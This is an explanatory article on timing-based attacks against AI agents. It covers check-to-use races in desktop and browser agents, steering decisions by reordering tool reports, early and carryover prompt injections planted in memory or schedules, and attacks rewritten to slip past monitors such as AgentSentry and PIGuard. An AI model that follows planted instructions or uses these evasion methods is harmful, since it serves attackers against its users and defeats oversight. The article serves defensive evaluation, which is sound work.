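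*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the delay between the screenshot examined by an agent operating a desktop computer and the click that follows. Over ten tasks with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

If relevant changes happen at random, *r* times a second on average, the chance that at least one falls in a gap of *g* seconds is

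1 − *e*^(−*rg*).

With one change a minute, the chance of a change during the gap is about 10 percent for a gap of 6.5 seconds and 0.2 percent for a gap of 0.13 seconds. The formula assumes that changes happen by chance, but an attacker who controls a web page knows when the agent loads it and can schedule a change for a few seconds later. The formula therefore greatly understates the danger of a long gap.

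### How many tasks leave a gap

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined how often everyday tasks expose an agent to such a race. They built their test, TOCTOU-Bench, from AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. After removing prompt-injection tasks and tasks that need only one tool call, they had 66 left. In 56 of these, one call reads something, such as a calendar, and a later call relies on it staying the same.

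Nobody attacked the agent in these tests. A task counts as vulnerable if a change at the wrong moment could matter, even if the result would be only a double-booked meeting. The researchers then tried three defenses with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024:

| Defense | How it works | Result on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | Rewords the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
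| State monitoring | Compares the agent's tool calls with a list of risky pairs and stops the agent at a match | Detected 25% of vulnerable reference sequences and 14% of those the agent planned |
| Tool fusing | Combines a risky pair of calls into one operation | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

Together, the defenses cut the share of executed runs with a vulnerability from 12 to 8 percent, or from about eight runs to five on 66 tasks. They also shortened the average gap from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds.

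The starting figure of 12 percent is hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans, which is 83 percent of the 66 tasks. The automatic monitor may have done the counting. It detects 14 percent of vulnerable plans, which would be about eight of the 55, or 12 percent of all tasks. If so, the count missed most vulnerable runs both before and after, and the true reduction is unknown.

The shorter gap is the more convincing result, but tool fusing saves time by removing the model's chance to consider what the first call returned. That is acceptable when a fixed rule can make the decision, such as paying a bill if the balance covers it, but not when the task requires judgment, such as reading a contract and signing it only if the terms are fair.

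### Ten browser agents on changing pages

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested what agents do when a page really does change. They ran ten open-source agents on nine invented web pages and five real websites, with three kinds of change:

- **Layout:** A pop-up or advertisement appears over the link that the agent is about to click. The Forbes homepage does this in ordinary use.
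- **Data:** An agent with instructions to buy a ticket for at most $600 sees a price of $500, but the price rises to $700 before it clicks.
- **Expiry:** A one-time password expires while the agent is still working. The agent may request another and be too slow again.

Seven of the agents failed in all 14 cases. They click a position on the screen, regardless of what is there by then. The other three (Agent-E, WebVoyager and Browser-Use) resisted the layout changes but failed every data and expiry case. They select a button by its identity in the page's code, so the click usually fails if the button disappears. This does not help when the button stays the same but the price beside it changes.

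The researchers added a recheck to one of the seven agents. A monitor records changes to the page while the agent plans. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if it finds a change, cancels the action and alerts the user. The agent failed in every case without the recheck, but took no wrong actions in ten runs of each case once it was added. A written warning to be careful about page updates made no difference, because the agent still chose its action from the old version of the page.

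The recheck added less than 0.05 seconds to each action and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds. An attacker would have trouble hitting that gap, because an agent's planning time varies and the attacker cannot observe it.

A cancelled action counts as a success in this test, even though the user's task remains unfinished. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes can also trigger the alarm. If a page changes once a minute on average and the agent needs ten seconds to plan each action, the recheck would cancel about 15 percent of actions, or about eight in a run of 50. A narrower check would cause fewer interruptions, but its designer would have to predict which changes matter.

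For desktop agents, Xu tested a recheck that compares a new screenshot and the list of open windows with the earlier ones. It stopped all 180 attacks that visibly changed the screen. It missed 44 of the 45 attacks that changed what a web page would do without changing how the page looked, and caught the other by accident. Xu assumes that the attacker can already run software on the user's computer, whereas the attacker in the browser study only needs to control a page that the agent visits.

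### True reports in a chosen order

Many agents call several tools at once to save time, and some pass each result to the model as soon as it arrives, so the slowest tool's result comes last. In *ChronosAttack*, Moafi and Vashagh (2026) consider an attacker who can delay results but cannot change, add or remove any. Filters and integrity checks find nothing wrong because every result is genuine.

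The study treats order sensitivity and steerability as separate properties. An agent is order-sensitive if its decision depends on the order of the reports, and steerable if some order makes the attacker's chosen option more likely. Suppose an agent picks option A when the cost report comes last and option B otherwise. It is very order-sensitive, but an attacker who wants option C gains nothing by rearranging the reports.

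To measure steering, let ρ(π) be the share of trials in which the agent chooses the attacker's target when the reports arrive in order π. If π₀ is the natural order and πₐ the attacker's, the effect of the attack is

Δ = ρ(πₐ) − ρ(π₀).

Order sensitivity does not depend on a target. The researchers measure it by comparing how often two runs disagree when they use the same order and when they use different orders. Disagreement under the same order shows how much the model varies by chance. They also calculate the mutual information between the order Π and the decision *Y*,

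*I*(Π; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | Π),

where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The result is zero if the order reveals nothing about the decision. It is one bit if the order completely settles a choice between two equally likely options.

### The tree-planting task

In one task, an agent chooses among three tree-planting programs using four reports. The equity report favors one program, the heat report favors another, and the reports on tree survival and cost favor the third. The attacker's target is the program the equity report favors.

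Alibaba's Qwen3 chose the target in none of 30 trials when the equity report came first, which was the natural order, and in all 30 when the report came last. The researchers had instructed the model not to treat the order of arrival as a sign of importance.

The table shows the share of trials in which each model chose the target in the natural order and then in the attacker's order. The attacker fixed one order for each task in advance and used it on every model.

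| Model | Software release | Microgrid | Tree planting | Water supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 57% → 93% | 80% → 90% | 3% → 3% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93% → 90% | 10% → 30% | 47% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3 | 0% → 100% | 0% → 70% | 0% → 100% | 0% → 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20% → 90% | 13% → 67% | 93% → 77% | 100% → 100% |

The target's share of choices rose by at least 37 percentage points in eight of the 16 combinations. But in tree planting, the order that fully controlled Qwen3 had no effect on Terra and moved Claude slightly away from the target. In an earlier task about cloud backups, the attacker's order cut Gemini's choices of the target from 100 to 7 percent. An attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses could therefore make the desired choice less likely. In the water-supply task, three of the models already chose the target every time,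 so the attack could not increase how often they chose it.

Terra was still slightly sensitive to order in the tree-planting task. Two of its runs disagreed 10 percent of the time when they had the same order and 13 percent when they had different orders. For Qwen3, the rates were 7 and 52 percent. The mutual information was 0.15 bits for Terra and 0.90 for Qwen3.

A more persistent attacker can search for a more effective order. The researchers tried all 24 orders of the four reports ten times on each model, picked the most effective one and tested it in new trials. The share of trials in which the model chose the target rose from 0 to 60 percent for Terra, from 37 to 100 percent for Gemini and from 0 to 97 percent for Qwen3. The researchers found no stronger order for Claude, which already favored the target. Testing only a single fixed order would have wrongly suggested that nobody could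 steer Terra.

The search used 240 trials per model. An attacker might collect that much evidence from an agent that makes the same kind of decision every day, but probably not from one that makes it only once.

### Why taking control of the order is not enough

Moafi and Vashagh tested four defenses, all of which stop the attacker from choosing the order in which the model reads the reports. The last column gives each defense's clearest failure in the tree-planting task, compared with the same model's choices when it read the reports in their natural order.

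| Defense | What the agent does | Choices of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Waits for all the reports and reads them together in a set order | Gemini: 60%, up from 37% |
| Random order | Reads the reports in a new random order for each decision | Qwen3: 40%, up from 0% |
| Vote | Decides once for each of the 24 orders and accepts an option with at least 16 votes | Qwen3: 70%, up from 0% |
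| Independent summaries | Summarizes each report separately, then decides from the summaries in a set order | Terra: 3%, up from 0% |

The first three can fail because the new arrangement may also favor the target. For example, about half of the possible orders led Qwen3 to the target, so a random order often produced the result the attacker wanted.

Independent summaries worked best and needed only five or six model calls per decision, compared with five for the undefended agent and 24 for the vote. But they also changed decisions when there was no attack, shifting about 30 percentage points of Gemini's choices between options. Since the tasks have no right answer, no one can tell whether those decisions became better or worse.

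Because there is no right answer, the attack results also can't show how often an agent would make a mistake. They show only how far a decision can shift. An agent may be harder to sway when the evidence clearly favors one option.

The researchers also replayed the reports in the chosen order instead of delaying live tools, so they did not test whether an attacker could cause the necessary delays in a working system. Some orders would require little control over timing, though. The fixed attack in the tree-planting task only moves the first report to the end, and whoever supplies that report might do this by answering slowly.

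### Reading a planted instruction early

Prompt injection changes what the agent reads. Mou and colleagues found that it succeeds more often when the agent reads the injected text early. They compared injections at the earliest point the agent would reach, the second earliest, and a random point, using 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments with 512 tools.

In the main tests, the injection style used for this comparison succeeded 59 percent of the time against GPT-5, 33 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73 percent against DeepSeek-V3.2. The automated attacker in those tests prioritized early points, so these rates probably overstate the risk from an instruction that an agent reads late. An older injection style succeeded against GPT-5 only about 1 percent of the time.

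Early placement may work better for at least two reasons. The agent has more steps left to follow the instruction, and it has done less of the user's task, so the planted text has less to compete with. The experiment cannot separate these reasons. The early and late texts also appeared in different places, such as an email or a database record, which could affect how the agent treats them. A cleaner test would return the same text from the same tool and vary only the step.

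Within a single tool's reply, position had the opposite effect, and instructions in later fields succeeded more often. Attacks also worked much better when tools returned free text than when they returned data with labeled fields, so developers may be able to reduce the risk without changing the model.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSentry*, found that in most of their attacked runs, the agent's next proposed action changed as soon as it had read the planted text. In a smaller group, the change came one or two turns later. However, most of the tasks were short, so delayed effects had little time to appear.

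### One planted note and many later runs

Some agents keep a memory file that they read at the start of every session, or a schedule that wakes them when the user is away. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, use the term carryover attack for the following sequence:

1. An attacker puts an instruction in an email or web page and does nothing more.
2. The agent reads it and copies it into its own memory or schedule.
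3. In a later session, the agent finds the instruction there and carries it out.

The success rate is the product of two probabilities:

Pr(success) = Pr(planting) × Pr(triggering | planting).

The researchers tested 30 attacks through the schedule and 36 through memory on Nanobot, an open-source assistant. For comparison, they also tested 35 attacks that acted immediately. After each attempt to plant an instruction, they ran five later rounds, each in a fresh session. The percentages below are shares of all attempts.

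| Model | Schedule: planted | Triggered in round 1 | Triggered in round 5 | Memory: planted | Triggered in round 1 | Triggered in round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 3% | 3% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 22% | 17% | 17% |
| GLM-5 | 40% | 37% | 33% | 25% | 11% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 57% | 50% | 47% | 31% | 36% |
| Qwen3 | 93% | 77% | 70% | 67% | 44% | 42% |

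The models differed mainly in how easily an attacker could plant the instruction. Once it was in the schedule, it usually took effect, almost as often in round five as in round one. This is unsurprising because the stored text did not change and each round started from almost the same input.

The memory results are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because every follow-up request concerned the subject of the planted note, while real users would often ask about something else. The figures for GPT-5.4 also come from only one planted schedule entry and three planted notes.

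Carryover attacks make harm harder to measure because it can occur after the session in which the agent was deceived. For example, an attacker may get an agent to add a line to its schedule. Nanobot's default schedule wakes the agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day, and the planted line can cause harm each time. A tester therefore has to count later sessions as part of the episode. The critical window is the moment when the agent writes the line, but the deception persists after the attacker's brief involvement.

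Xu and colleagues tried three defenses, and most of the benefit came from preventing the write:

- General advice to treat stored text with caution cut planting in GLM-5's schedule from 40 to 3 percent and stopped it completely in Claude. In Qwen3's memory, planting rose from 67 to 83 percent.
- Explicit permission to edit the files and challenge suspicious entries led to no deletions or corrections in any later round.
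- Labels that marked stored text as untrusted cut the overall success rate from 67 to 49 percent for Qwen3, from 24 to 12 percent for GLM-5 and from 17 to 3 percent for Claude.

In a later session, a planted note looks much like one the user wanted. Software outside the model could hold every new schedule entry until the user approves it, or restrict the addresses the agent may send data to. The researchers recommend such controls but did not test them. They repeated the memory attacks on a second agent program, Hermes. Success rates fell for all four models tested there, from 53 to 28 percent for Qwen3, but none fell to zero.

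### Distant steps with a close link

Memory makes it unreliable for a monitor to treat an action as safe just because the agent last read untrusted text many steps earlier. Suppose an agent reads a planted instruction at step 5, saves it in a note at step 6, opens the note at step 24 and sends an email at step 25. The agent sends the email 20 steps after reading the instruction, but only three links connect the two events: reading to saving, saving to opening, and opening to sending.

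*Structurally Close, Temporally Distant* (Hossain and Haldar, 2026) measures two distances from an agent's logs. The sequence distance, *D*ₜ, is the number of steps. The influence distance, *D*ᵢ, is the length of the shortest path that can follow recorded links as well as steps. A link might be a note that the agent saves and later opens, or an identifier that one tool returns and another uses. Extra links cannot make the shortest path longer, so *D*ᵢ is never greater than *D*ₜ.

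The researchers compared 454 pairs of untrusted text and sensitive action, from 360 runs. The median sequence distance was 23 steps, and the median influence distance was 12 links. In one run, the sequence distance was 16 steps and the influence distance was 5 links. The influence distance was shorter in 97 percent of pairs. When the researchers left out links between a tool call and its own result, the most debatable type of link, it was shorter in 91 percent. In a set of banking tasks, it was shorter in only 34 percent of pairs. Those runs were much shorter and had no notes to save and reopen.

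A short influence distance shows that a path exists, but it doesn't show that the planted text caused the action. For two older OpenAI models, the difference between the two distances did not reliably predict whether an attack would succeed. The number of steps had some predictive value, as the odds of success fell by about 10 percent with each additional step.

That finding is compatible with the advantage of early injection. Mou and colleagues varied how soon the agent read the text, while Hossain and Haldar counted the steps between the text and the action. An instruction that an agent reads early can still take effect at the next step.

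Hossain and Haldar also tested a rule that blocks a sensitive action if untrusted text is within a set influence distance. The table shows how many more decisions it blocked than the same rule based on the number of steps.

| Maximum distance | Extra attack decisions blocked, out of 201 | Extra harmless decisions blocked, out of 73 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 (2%) | 0 |
| 5 | 23 (11%) | 3 (4%) |
| 8 | 48 (24%) | 15 (21%) |
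| 10 | 71 (35%) | 34 (47%) |

At a distance of 10, the extra blocks affected harmless decisions more than attacks. At a distance of 2, they caused no false alarms, but the five extra detections are too few to rule out chance. Influence distance is therefore better for choosing which actions to review than for blocking them automatically.

### Rechecking, atomic operations and delay

A recheck just before the action adds little time if ordinary software can do it. Suppose a run has 16 steps of 6.5 seconds each, or 104 seconds in total. Comparing screenshots takes less than 0.1 seconds per step, so it adds less than 1.6 seconds to the run. Xu estimates that asking a model to check again would take about five seconds per step, or about 80 seconds for the run. If only two steps are irreversible, using the model just for those would add about 10 seconds.

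Software comparisons detect changes, but they cannot show whether planted text influenced the decision. AgentSentry tests for this after a tool returns a result, by determining what the agent would do next with the original text and with a copy that has any instructions removed. If the proposed action disappears with the cleaned copy, the planted text was probably responsible. AgentSentry then continues the task with the cleaned text.

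With the defense, none of 949 attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against any of the three models that Zhang and colleagues tested, but harmless tasks took 38.0 seconds on average instead of 17.1. In a separate test with longer delays between the planted text and the action, 11 of 96 attacks succeeded, and the defense became less effective as the delay grew. It also intervened in 9 of 96 harmless tasks.

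The researchers also designed attacks to defeat AgentSentry. Of the 19 that worked without a defense, two still succeeded against AgentSentry. Both presented a false recipient as an ordinary fact, so there was no instruction for it to remove. Fabricated market news gets past filters for the same reason.

An atomic operation combines the check and the action so that nothing can happen between them. A storage service can do this with version numbers. For example, an agent can request that a file be deleted only if it is still version 7, and the request fails if someone has changed the file. This adds almost no delay unless the request fails, in which case the agent has to check the file again.

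The service has to offer such an operation, and web browsers generally do not. Jiang and colleagues propose that a browser could carry out a click only if the target still matches conditions set by the agent. Alternatively, it could briefly freeze part of the page. Either would close the remaining 0.13-second gap on the page itself. A dishonest seller could still change the price on its own computers after the click, so the purchase request should also include the highest price the buyer will accept.

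Delayed commitment gives defenders time to stop or undo an agent's action before it becomes final. Rashidi describes systems that hold an agent's file changes for review or group its actions so that the software can undo them together. One of them, DeltaBox, can save a state or restore an earlier one in less than ten milliseconds, so protecting files this way slows the agent very little. But restoring the agent's computer does not recall an email or reverse a bank transfer. Software has to hold those actions until someone or something has reviewed them, so the delay lasts as long as the review.

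Waiting also leaves more time between checking an action and carrying it out. If a manager approves a payment at 2:00 and the software sends it at 2:10, the account details could change in those ten minutes. The delay helps only if the software checks the details against the approved version at 2:10, ideally as part of the same operation that sends the money. Permissions can go out of date in the same way. Rashidi describes a system, PORTICO, that withdraws each permission as soon as the subtask that needed it is finished.

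Some actions cannot be delayed for long. If an agent pauses a login for ten minutes while someone reviews it, the one-time password will probably expire, and the agent will have to start again.

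## Why evaluations miss brief failures

Rechecks and delays take time, so developers apply them mainly to the steps that matter most. A typical evaluation does not help them identify those steps. It averages the system's results over many runs, and that average can be excellent even if one well-timed deception would defeat the system every time.

### Averages over steps

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps in each episode, and one of them decides the outcome. If an attacker fools the agent at that step in every episode, the agent is still 99.9 percent accurate but loses every episode. A second agent, with no attacker, makes one mistake per episode at a random step. It has the same accuracy but loses only one episode in 1,000 on average. If a mistake costs $50,000 at the decisive step and $1 at any other, the first agent's mistakes cost $50,000 per episode, while the second agent's cost about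 $51 on average.

Measuring the loss per episode distinguishes these two agents, but only if the test includes the attack often enough. An agent that earns $100 in each of 9,999 episodes and loses $50,000 in the remaining one still averages about $95. A developer could easily mistake the $5 drop for ordinary variation. The worst result, or the average of the worst few, is more informative than the overall average.

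### Attacks at random times

Many tests interfere with the system at random times. If the critical window lasts *w* seconds in a run of *T* seconds, a random instant falls inside it with probability

*p* = *w* / *T*.

For a 2-second window in a 50-second run, *p* is 4 percent. Each run misses the window with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a probability *c* of at least one hit, a tester needs

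*n* ≥ ln(1 − *c*) / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.04 and *c* = 0.95, this gives 73.4, so the tester needs 74 runs. With only 20 runs, the tester has a 44 percent chance of missing the window every time. For small *p*, the number of runs needed for 95 percent confidence is approximately 3/*p*.

Attacks that have to last for some time are harder to place. Suppose an attack lasts *d* seconds and must overlap the window by at least *m* seconds. It can start no earlier than *d* − *m* seconds before the window opens and no later than *m* seconds before it closes. If the start time is equally likely to be anywhere in a range of *T* seconds, then

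*p* = (*w* + *d* − 2*m*) / *T*.

A well-timed attack may also fail to deceive the system, which lowers *p* further. The table applies these formulas to the same 2-second window.

| Attack | Chance of success per run | Runs needed for a 95% chance of one success |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous, always deceives the system | 4% | 74 |
| Instantaneous, deceives it half the time | 2% | 149 |
| Lasts 2.5 seconds, at least 1.5 of them in the window | 3% | 99 |
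| Lasts 1.5 seconds, all of them in the window | 1% | 299 |
| Instantaneous, but the window opens in only one run in 20 | 0.2% | 1,497 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, because many dangerous situations arise only from an unusual combination of circumstances. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes this problem in driving, where safety-critical events are rare among an enormous number of possible traffic situations.

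Random timing works better when windows of vulnerability are wide. In Zhou and colleagues' OpenPilot simulations, randomly timed attacks caused hazards in about 40 percent of runs, roughly half the rate of the strongest attack.

If the tester can repeat a run exactly, evenly spaced attacks are much more efficient than random ones. A tester who attacks at second 1 in the first run, second 3 in the next, and so on is certain to hit any 2-second window within 25 runs and will learn where it is. The exposure modes in ARB4WM, by Zhang and colleagues, instead spread the attacked frames through each run. This takes fewer runs but cannot identify which frame caused a failure.

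### Test environments that stand still

Many tests of language-model agents pause the environment while the model is thinking. The inbox or web page stays the same between the model's last check and its action, however long the model takes, so a check-to-use race cannot occur.

*ARE* (2025) describes VendingBench, a benchmark in which an agent deals with simulated customers. Time advances only when the agent acts, and the simulation delivers new events, such as purchases, in a batch each morning.

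*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the environment changes on its own. Its 1,120 scenarios take place on a simulated smartphone with twelve apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. The clock keeps running while the model thinks, so messages can arrive and deadlines can pass before it acts. In one scenario, the model has to ask colleagues who will order a cab, then order one itself if nobody has replied after three minutes. Software checks every action that changes something, including whether it happened within the permitted time.

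The most capable model in the study did worst when time mattered:

| Model | Success on long sequences of actions | Success on timed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 8.1% |

The researchers then repeated the timed tasks without counting the model's thinking time. GPT-5's score with high reasoning rose from 0.0 to 34.4 percent, and Sonnet's rose from 8.1 to 26.7 percent. A test that ignored thinking time would therefore have ranked GPT-5 ahead of Sonnet on these tasks, and a company relying on it would have chosen the model that missed every deadline when thinking time counted.

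Part of the difficulty came from the test software, which let the agent make only one tool call at a time, even though some timed tasks needed several actions almost at once. But this restriction applied both with and without thinking time, so it does not explain the difference between the two. The models tested are from 2025, and a faster model would lose less time.

Gaia2 does not include attacks on the agent. One group of its scenarios adds tool errors and irrelevant events such as spam, but at random moments, so they would rarely fall within a narrow window of vulnerability. To test for a check-to-use race, a developer could keep Gaia2's running clock and change a relevant fact just after the agent reads it. Similarly, a test that always returns tool results in one order cannot detect the order sensitivity that Moafi and Vashagh found.

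A stopped clock can also exaggerate a risk by giving the attacker extra time, as it did in the game-playing experiments.

### One attempt per attack

Many tests try each attack only once, although a language model can respond differently to the same input. When CAISI made 25 attempts at each of its five injected tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If task *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

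1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ.

The following rates are invented, but they reproduce both of CAISI's averages.

| Task | One attempt | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 100% |
| B | 90% | 100% |
| C | 80% | 100% |
| D | 20% | 99.6% |
| E | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 57% | 80% |

Repetition barely changes the assessment of tasks A, B, C and E, but for task D it makes a seemingly modest risk nearly certain.

If an attack on an agent that pays invoices every morning has a 2 percent chance of working each day, it has a 99.9 percent chance of working at least once in a year. A test should therefore allow as many attempts as a real attacker would have.

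A series of failed attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If an attack has an 11.3 percent chance of working each time, all 25 attempts will fail in about 5 percent of 25-attempt tests. So after 25 failures, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that the success rate is below about 11.3 percent.

Averages over repeated attempts can also hide differences between scenarios. Claude Opus 5's attack success rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts could mean that every scenario has the same very small chance of success on each attempt. In that case, an attacker who tried once a day for a year would succeed about 39 percent of the time. It could also mean that attacks almost always work in 2 percent of scenarios and never work in the rest, so a year of attempts would barely raise the rate. Results for each scenario would show which is true.

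An evaluation that only repeats old attacks can miss failures if the developer has already trained the model to resist those attacks. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks against Claude 3.5 Sonnet using some of the tasks in one simulated office, then tried them on tasks they had held back. The new attacks succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest existing attack. They also worked unchanged in three other simulated settings.

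CAISI reports that in the later competition with 13 models, attacks that worked on the more robust models often transferred to less robust ones, but not the reverse. A tester with limited time should therefore probably develop attacks on the most robust model first and then try them on the others.

### Alarms that come too late

Researchers usually score a detector by how many attacks it flags and how many false alarms it raises. These scores don't measure when the alarm comes. A better measure for brief attacks is the share in which the response time is shorter than the time to hazard.

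Suppose an attack causes a hazard after 3 seconds and a correction takes 1.5 seconds. One detector flags 95 percent of attacks after 4 seconds, and another flags 70 percent after half a second. The first scores higher on the usual measure, the share of attacks detected, but it flags them too late to prevent the hazard. The second leaves enough time for a correction in 70 percent of attacks.

To measure delay in an agent's run, a tester needs to know when the attack began and when it took effect. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) provides this information for 12,536 artificial runs by labeling each of their 71,024 steps as benign, injection point, hijacked (the agent serves the attacker) or failed injection (the agent reads the planted instruction but refuses it).

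The runs include three kinds of successful attack. In a full hijack, the agent serves the attacker from the step after the injection until the end. In a partial hijack, it serves the attacker for one or two steps and then returns to the user's task. In a delayed attack, it continues the user's task for a while, serves the attacker for one step, and then resumes the user's task.

Pinjari and Saint-Germain tested a simple statistical detector that uses surface features of the run:

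| Kind of attack | Attacks detected |
|---|---|
| Full hijack | 88.0% |
| Delayed | 23.1% |
| Partial hijack | 8.2% |
| All attacks | 55.4% |

The detector works well on the persistent attacks but misses most of the brief ones. It would have looked much better if the test data had contained only full hijacks, which is why the mix of attacks in a test matters. A more sophisticated detector would presumably do better on all three kinds.

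Even a correct detection in this test could come too late. Suppose an agent reads the planted instruction at step 3 of a seven-step run and sends a stolen file at step 6. A detector that examines the finished run gets full credit for flagging it, although the file has already been sent. The benchmark also scores whether a detector can identify the injection point and the hijacked steps, but not how soon it does so. The benchmark's labels would make it easy to score timing too, and in this run only an alarm before step 6 should count.

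One openly available model generated all the labelled runs to a set pattern, so real attacks may look different. The researchers used an AI judge to screen the data, but it mistook harmless runs for attacks when they contained suspicious-looking text, so the researchers also checked 1,200 runs by hand.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, measure the delay between an injection and its effect. If the agent reads the injected text in turn *t*(inj) and first departs from the user's task in turn *t*(dev), the attack latency is

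Λ = *t*(dev) − *t*(inj).

To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers divide Λ by the length of the attacked run or of a clean run of the same task, whichever is longer. If the agent reads the text in turn 4 and departs from the task in turn 9, Λ is 5. If the attacked run has 12 turns and the clean run has 10, the normalized latency is 5/12, or about 0.42.

The researchers rewrote 48 existing attacks by hand so that each harmful action came several turns later, as part of what looked like a normal workflow. The attacker's goal, the place of the injection and the targeted tool stayed the same. The rewritten attacks succeeded much more often against three defenses:

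| Defense | Original attacks that succeeded, out of 48 | Rewritten attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign | 3 | 10 |
| TSGuard | 4 | 26 |
| PIGuard | 7 | 16 |

The increase cannot come from new goals, but delay may not be the only cause. The rewriting also made the text less conspicuous, so a defense might have missed the new wording even if the agent had acted on it immediately.

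A long latency can also help the defender. Yang and colleagues treat it as time in which the agent is compromised without anyone noticing, but the harm has not yet happened, so a monitor could still stop it during those turns. Latency favors the attacker when a defense looks for a sudden change right after the injection, but the defender when every sensitive action goes through a separate check.

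### Searching for rare failures

A tester can search for failures instead of waiting for one to turn up. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues did this in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) for two simulated agents, one that drives a car and one that keeps a human figure standing. The standing agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. A random test would need more than 300,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent's entire training used.

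The difficulty is that a search needs some failures to learn from. Uesato and colleagues took them from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed much more often:

1. Record the starting situation and the outcome of each training episode. For the car, the starting situation is the shape of the track.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure in any situation.
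3. Generate many new situations and choose the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Run the finished agent in that situation. If it succeeds, generate a new set and try again.

The table gives results for the typical agent. The last column includes the time needed to train the predictor.

| Task | Episodes to find a failure, random test | Episodes with the search | Reduction in episodes | Reduction in total time |
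|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times | 27 times |
| Standing | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times | 61 times |

When simulations run quickly, training the predictor takes most of the time, so the reduction in total time is the better guide. The reduction in episodes matters more for physical tests, because each one needs a real car and a safety driver.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed, so it may miss a weakness that develops late in training. It also selects only situations that could arise naturally. To look for brief attacks, a tester would have to include the false input's start time, duration and type in each situation, so that the predictor could learn which moments are dangerous.

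### Near-collisions during a five-second delay

Adaptive stress testing keeps the starting situation fixed and searches through the events that could follow it, step by step. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an approaching aircraft and tells them to climb or descend. A reinforcement learning algorithm controlled random events in the simulation, mainly the pilots' own maneuvers. It received a score for each run:

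score = ln *p*(1) + ln *p*(2) + … + *R* if the aircraft nearly collide, or − *d* if they do not.

Here *p*(*t*) measures how likely the events at step *t* are in real flight, *R* is a bonus, and *d* is the closest distance between the aircraft. The distance term rewards the algorithm for getting closer to a collision, and the likelihood terms discourage absurd maneuvers.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 simulated encounters. With the same computing time, random simulation found none, so the speed-up cannot be calculated.

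Several of the near-collisions depended on a brief event. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first warning. In one encounter, the system told an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted. The aircraft was then below the other one, so climbing took it toward the other aircraft. The system reversed its advice, but the pilot took another three seconds to respond, which was too late. The original advice had become wrong between the warning and the response, just as a web page can change between an agent's check and its click.

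Warning pilots earlier would prevent some of these cases but would also cause more unnecessary alerts. Lee and colleagues treat this tradeoff as a judgment about relative probabilities rather than a simple fault to correct, because many of the encounters involved maneuvers that pilots almost never make.

They also compared ACAS X with the older system, TCAS, by searching for encounters in which only one of them failed. Starting from 2,700 encounters in each direction, they found 28 flight paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS failed. A developer could use the same method to check whether a change that closes one critical window has opened another.

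*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the approach to cars and replaced the original search algorithm with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur and used less computing. For deliberate attacks, though, the search should favor attacks that need little access, time or precision instead of the most likely failures, because an attacker can make an unlikely event happen.

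### From finding a failure to estimating its frequency

A search deliberately visits dangerous situations more often than they occur, so its raw failure rate is far too high. Importance sampling corrects for this. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of situation *x* in ordinary use and *q*(*x*) its density in the test. Let *c*(*x*) be 1 if the system fails and 0 if it does not. The estimated failure rate from *n* tests is

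(1/*n*) × [*w*(*x*₁)*c*(*x*₁) + … + *w*(*x*ₙ)*c*(*x*ₙ)], where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

A failure in a situation that the test visits ten times too often therefore counts for only a tenth.

Suppose that in the same 50-second run, interference always causes a failure inside the 2-second window and never outside it. The tester places half of 100 attacks inside the window and half outside. Inside the window, the probability density of attack times is 0.02 per second in ordinary use and 0.25 in the test, so each failure has a weight of 0.02 / 0.25, or 0.08. The 50 failures give an estimated failure rate of 50 × 0.08 / 100, or 4 percent, which is correct. The standard error is 0.4 percentage points. With random timing, the same precision would take 2,400 runs.

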